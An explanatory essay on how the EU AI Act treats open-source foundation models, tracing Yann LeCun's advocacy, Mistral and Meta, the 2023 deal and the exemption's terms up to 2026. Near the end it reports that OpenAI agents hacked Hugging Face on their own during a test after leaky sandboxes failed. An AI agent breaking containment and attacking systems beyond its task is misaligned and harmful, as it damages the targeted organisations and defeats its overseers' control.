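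O's move from government to Mistral led to a quarrel on X in late November. Tegmark wrote that former officeholders "should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio", in a post that Meyer quotes. LeCun took O's side and complained of "ignominious accusations of corruption". The conflict of interest that Tegmark described was real.

LeCun posted often about Mistral that autumn, usually to praise its models, but rarely about the three governments. He discussed their stance in only three of his posts in the Hugging Face archives for these weeks. One is his defence of O, and the other two are reactions to the deal.

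### The case for binding rules

Many AI researchers wanted the opposite of what the three governments proposed. Hinton, Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of LeCun, signed two open letters that The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* quotes at length. They argued that only a model's developer knows its training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weaknesses, so if the developer doesn't deal with a severe risk, nobody further down the chain can. They thought a voluntary code was too fragile because "even a single unsafe model" could endanger the public.

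They also said the rules would burden few companies. Marcus's *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* reproduces their estimate that binding rules would cover fewer than 20 developers worldwide, each with a capitalisation above $100 million, compared with thousands of European companies that might deploy the models.

The signatories' estimate of fewer than 20 counted only developers of "high-impact" models, while Article 28b of the text Parliament had adopted covered every foundation model on the market, including those of volunteer groups. The signatories were in effect defending something like Spain's upper tier, which made their position more reasonable than the one LeCun had been attacking since June. Meta would surely have been one of the developers counted. Mistral had raised $113 million by June, enough money to qualify, though its first model was small.

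Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) published a similar compromise on 1 December. All developers would disclose information at minimal extra cost, and stricter duties would start once a model had a significant impact on society. By then, however, the developer of an open model could no longer recall its weights.

In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, published in Le Monde, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other specialists argued that European manufacturers of aircraft, cars and medical technology have built their reputation on controlling critical functions safely. Exempting the makers of foundation models from the law would leave these manufacturers solely liable for unreliable components. The signatories also thought that compliance would serve as a label of trust and help European model developers compete.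 Not everyone in those industries agreed, since the chairman of Airbus had helped to organise the June letter.

The *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, Nicolas Miailhe's organisation, estimates that complying with Article 28b, the heaviest set of duties under discussion, would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. The estimate comes from an advocate of binding rules, but the June letter's signatories had warned of disproportionate costs without giving a figure.

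The estimate covers only models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, however. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in its training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so the training took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is just below the range, and most other open models of 2023 were smaller still. EleutherAI had also raised some problems that money doesn't solve, so the estimate is a good answer to Meta and Google but not to volunteers.

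### The deal and LeCun's reaction

The final trilogue began on 6 December and ran through the night. The next morning, *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) reported on a leaked compromise that might exempt open-source models from strict regulation. Later in the session, the hardest disputes were about law enforcement. The negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December.

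The deal kept binding rules for models, in two tiers. All general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and those above a threshold of training computation would have more. The three governments had opposed both binding rules and tiers, but they still gained a lot, because most developers got much lighter duties than Parliament had voted for in June. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mensch later told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". In March 2025 he still thought the law might have been premature and too focused on technology, but considered it "in a workable state", according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*.

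During the negotiations, Mistral and other start-ups had worried that the Act would effectively "kill" European AI companies. Within days of the deal, Mistral announced that it had raised $415 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties*. Its investors evidently weren't afraid of the law as agreed, but they might have been afraid of Article 28b, so the fundraising doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were unfounded.

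Mistral also released the weights of a stronger model, Mixtral 8x7B, two days after the agreement. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the release to illustrate gaps in the deal, including the lack of mandatory basic safety standards and the unsolved problem of open-source models. Its author, the law professor Philipp Hacker, had congratulated the negotiators a few days earlier, but his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) already listed the treatment of open source among his criticisms. Open-source advocates were more optimistic. In *EU AI Act final version appears to include promising changes* (2023), Creative Commons hoped that the protections would go to models whose openness provides real transparency.

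LeCun was pleased at first and congratulated the three governments "for not giving up on open source models". He quoted a Washington Post report that the law gave such models broad exemptions, and shared a post in which Julian Togelius judged the Act "less bad than feared". Nobody had yet written the final legal text, and early accounts differed on how far the exemptions went.

A few days later LeCun was less satisfied. He posted, "EU AI Act: it's not over yet," and called regulating foundation models a bad idea, "added late in the text and rightfully fought against by Macron's government".

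Marcus called this "a flagrant lie" in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*. He pointed out that rules for such models first appeared in mid-May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and that the French government had proposed them.

The dates support Marcus on the main point, that the rules were not added at the last minute. About 32 months passed between the Commission's proposal and the deal. France's text on general-purpose AI came 13 months in, and Parliament adopted Article 28b in the 26th month, with almost six months of negotiation ahead. But Marcus treats general-purpose AI and foundation models as the same thing, and the French text of 2022 dealt with systems that might be used in a high-risk setting. The detailed duties on models themselves came from Parliament in 2023, which was late compared with the rest of the law. "Late" is too vague for LeCun's statement to count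 as a flagrant lie. But the statement was misleading, because he praised Macron's government for fighting an idea without mentioning that France, under the same president, had helped to put it in the text.

Around Christmas he made a more serious accusation. In a French post in Hugging Face's *Yann LeCun Tweets*, he wrote that a mysterious organisation had financed a propaganda campaign in the weeks before the negotiations to get open-source AI banned across Europe. None of the texts under negotiation would have banned it outright, and Bengio, Hinton and Marcus had asked for duties on a small number of large developers. But Article 28b contained some duties that volunteer groups could not meet, which may amount to a ban for those groups. Spain's proposal would have spared most volunteers the heaviest of these duties, but France and Germany asked Spain to withdraw it.

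## What the exemption became, and LeCun's position up to 2026

### What a free licence buys

The final AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 with two open-source exemptions. The first, Article 2(12), covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024), it exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. Those rules cover systems that interact directly with people, so the exemption doesn't apply to open-source chatbots, the most obvious product to build with a language model.

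Models have a separate exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Without it, the provider of any general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it to regulators on request;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their products;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere;
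- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The exemption removes the duties to document the model, give information to other companies and appoint a representative. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission (2025) explained in its July 2025 guidelines that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law. EleutherAI and its partners had made a similar point with the Lensa example. But published weights don't reveal how a developer tested a model either, and the exemption removes the duty to document testing. A regulator may therefore have less information about an open model's testing than about a closed model's.

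To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include research-only licences, separate commercial licences for particular uses, and extra licensing above a certain number of monthly users. Developers may still require credit and forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction on use is proportionate.

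They also can't charge for the model itself, even if they give it free to academics and bill only companies. They can sell optional support or a premium version alongside it, which suits a company like Mistral.

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. Article 51 presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate models. The provider then has all the duties above and must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whatever the licence. This limit is consistent with exempting open models for their transparency, because transparency may help people find a dangerous capability but doesn't remove it.

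The guidelines also settle the question Keller raised about volunteers in May 2023, and the result is unfavourable to them. Uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. If a group of contributors develops the model, the group's coordinator is usually the provider.

People who adapt a model that someone else has released become providers only if their modification significantly changes the model. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission expected few modifications to meet this test for now.

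### Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1

Mistral 7B's Apache 2.0 licence qualifies because it allows all four freedoms. The model is also far too small to be presumed a systemic risk. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 7.3 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 230 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Mistral 7B might not be a general-purpose model under the Act. The Commission's indicative minimum is 10<sup>23</sup> operations, according to PPC Land (2025). Mistral 7B would pass that at about 2.3 trillion training tokens, but Mistral has not disclosed how many it used. If the model does count, Mistral must summarise the training data that it chose not to publish.

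Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, does not qualify for the exemption because of both its licence and its size. The licence's 700-million-user limit closely matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying restriction. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on more than 15 trillion tokens, which took at least 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Even if Meta switched to Apache 2.0, the model would still be presumed to pose systemic risk.

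| Duty | Mistral 7B, if it counts as general-purpose | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes, if the provider is outside the EU |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | Yes |

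The report of "broad exemptions" that LeCun shared after the December 2023 deal was therefore too optimistic. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". If the French company Mistral released a closed model the size of its open Mistral 7B, it would have only two more duties: preparing technical documentation and providing information to other companies. Small developers gained more from requirements the negotiators dropped for everyone, such as the quality management system that Parliament had wanted. The Llama models, which LeCun had done much to get released, don't qualify for the exemptions.

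### Enforcement and the Code of Practice

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's timetable set its enforcement powers to begin a year later. Those powers allow it to demand information, evaluate a model, order its recall, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025, including both examples above, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly meant to give companies more time to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

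A recall order is much weaker against an open model. The Commission could make Meta stop distributing the model, but neither the Commission nor Meta could delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Mistral signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, criticised the EU's whole approach. Meta must still comply with the law. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how their own measures meet the duties, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It says these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

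Meta's refusal suggests that Bengio, Hinton and Marcus were right in 2023 to think a voluntary code too fragile.

### What Mistral and Meta released next

Mistral had presented itself in 2023 as Europe's open alternative. On 26 February 2024, less than three months after the deal, it launched its best model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. The same day, it announced that Microsoft would offer the model on its cloud service and invest 15 million euros in the company. LeCun had described the French-led resistance as open AI against closed AI, but Mistral, one of the main beneficiaries of that resistance, was now selling a closed model.

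Mistral kept releasing open models and later opened its largest ones too. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports the release of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model meant to challenge China's dominance in open weights.

Meta, by contrast, kept the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, private at its launch in April 2026. According to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer in August under an Apache 2.0 licence, and the 30-billion-parameter model can run on a computer with a single consumer graphics chip. On 12 October, Meta introduced its most capable models, but only through its own services (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark.

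Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. In 2023, LeCun assigned colours to AI companies and said Google was "turning red". If he meant that Google was becoming less open, the description also fits Meta.

Kitson writes that the release of Muse Spark Open "aligns with" the Act's exemption for open-source models. The licence makes this very doubtful. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). The Commission lists both separate commercial licences for specific uses and payment above a certain scale as disqualifying. Meta's bans on military and critical-infrastructure uses might pass as safety restrictions,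 but the revenue limit has nothing to do with safety. Muse Glimmer is a much better candidate for the exemption.

Meta also put Muse Spark Open through more safety training, because outsiders would run it without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) adds that the company evaluated the model for the most severe risks and found that it met the company's own thresholds for release. LeCun had opposed making it a legal duty to check a model before anyone has built a product with it, and Meta now carries out such checks voluntarily.

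### LeCun after Meta

LeCun kept arguing for open models after the Act passed. In December 2024, he made the case for open-source AI at the UN Security Council. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, he wrote that people should see it as open models overtaking proprietary ones, not as China overtaking the United States.

He left Meta at the end of 2025. In a June 2026 interview at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he said that FAIR had been drawn into short-term work and that there was talk of restricting publications, according to French Tech Journal. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised about a billion euros to build "world models", which learn from images, sound and sensors as well as text and predict the results of an action.

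LeCun has kept defending open models since leaving Meta, even as Meta has become more closed, which is some evidence against the suspicion that he defended them because Meta paid him to. But he has a new interest, because AMI Labs depends on the idea that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and his view that these models aren't very dangerous rests partly on the same idea.

LeCun's argument is mostly the one he made in 2023. In a June 2026 keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he again warned that a few American and Chinese companies would control what people read and learn. He still accuses his opponents of wanting control. In November 2026 he wrote on X that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's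 Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban.

LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei speaking to the US Congress in 2023. In it, Amodei said that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public, which is true whatever his motives were.

#### The printing press

LeCun's newer arguments include a comparison with the printing press. He told the UN audience that limiting access to AI for security reasons is like limiting the press in the 15th century, and "akin to medieval obscurantism". He had made the same comparison a few days earlier at VivaTech, while attacking an American decision to cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, in a speech covered by TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

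The American decision is probably the best evidence for LeCun's position since 2023. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called it an unprecedented step towards making such cut-offs normal. The critics' main objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. That also makes them attractive to a government that worries about depending on Washington, because nobody can cut it off from a model it has already downloaded.

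But the comparison is a weak argument against the AI Act, because the Act doesn't forbid anyone from publishing or downloading weights and places only light duties on most open models. The comparison also fits some uses of AI better than others. Asking a model to explain a disease is much like looking it up in a book, but some AI agents can now break into a company's network, which has no parallel in books.

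#### Project Tapestry

After leaving Meta, LeCun and colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open AI, started Project Tapestry to train a shared model across many countries. Each participant trains on its own data with its own computers and shares only the resulting parameters. Anyone could then adapt the model to a particular language or culture. LeCun said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play a large part in such a project, but it "didn't quite fly".

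Tapestry addresses the objection to LeCun's comparison of Llama with Wikipedia that outsiders couldn't contribute to the shared model. It held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from the EU, India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. When the interviewer at VivaTech asked when it would happen, LeCun pointed to national models from Switzerland, the Emirates and India and said, "It's happening now." But those are separate models, and the difficult part is training one jointly.

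If Tapestry succeeds, it will also exceed the limit of the exemption. Its organisers want to train a frontier model, which would almost certainly take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A consortium of universities, companies and volunteers would then have the full systemic-risk duties, and its coordinator would probably be responsible for meeting them. EleutherAI described the burden on loosely organised groups in 2023, and Tapestry would face it at a much larger scale.

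### Are the models still too weak to matter?

LeCun still has a low opinion of what the models can do, as he did in 2023. He told the UN audience that language models "are not very smart" and mostly store and repeat knowledge. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and models "can invent new things a little bit". He thought people had greatly overstated the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapons.

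The exception matters a great deal because coding skill is much of what an attacker needs to break into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own during a test. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about this and similar incidents. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and said that the agents did what people had asked them to do, but that "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". A sandbox is a sealed environment meant to keep a program away from real systems.

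LeCun may well be right about the cause. But better sandboxes help only when the person running the model wants to contain it. Anyone can run an open-weight model, and a criminal who wants to attack a company won't build a sandbox. His explanation also assumes that the agents were capable of a real attack, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models are too weak to need rules.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models, so keeping weights private didn't prevent the attack. But for the same reason, the attack isn't evidence that anyone can carry out a similar one with an open model.

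How reassuring that is depends on how quickly open models catch up. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 85. Those scores don't measure how far open models are from OpenAI's best. Meta shipped a version of Muse Spark in August and published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is based on that version, in October. This gives a rough idea of how short the delay can be for one company.

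In hindsight, LeCun's weakest argument was that misuse would take 2,000 GPUs and a lot of money. Meta demonstrated Muse Spark Open fixing bugs and adding features to an app on two Apple desktop computers, without a data centre. The weights are free to download, and neither Meta nor the Commission can see what someone does with them at home.
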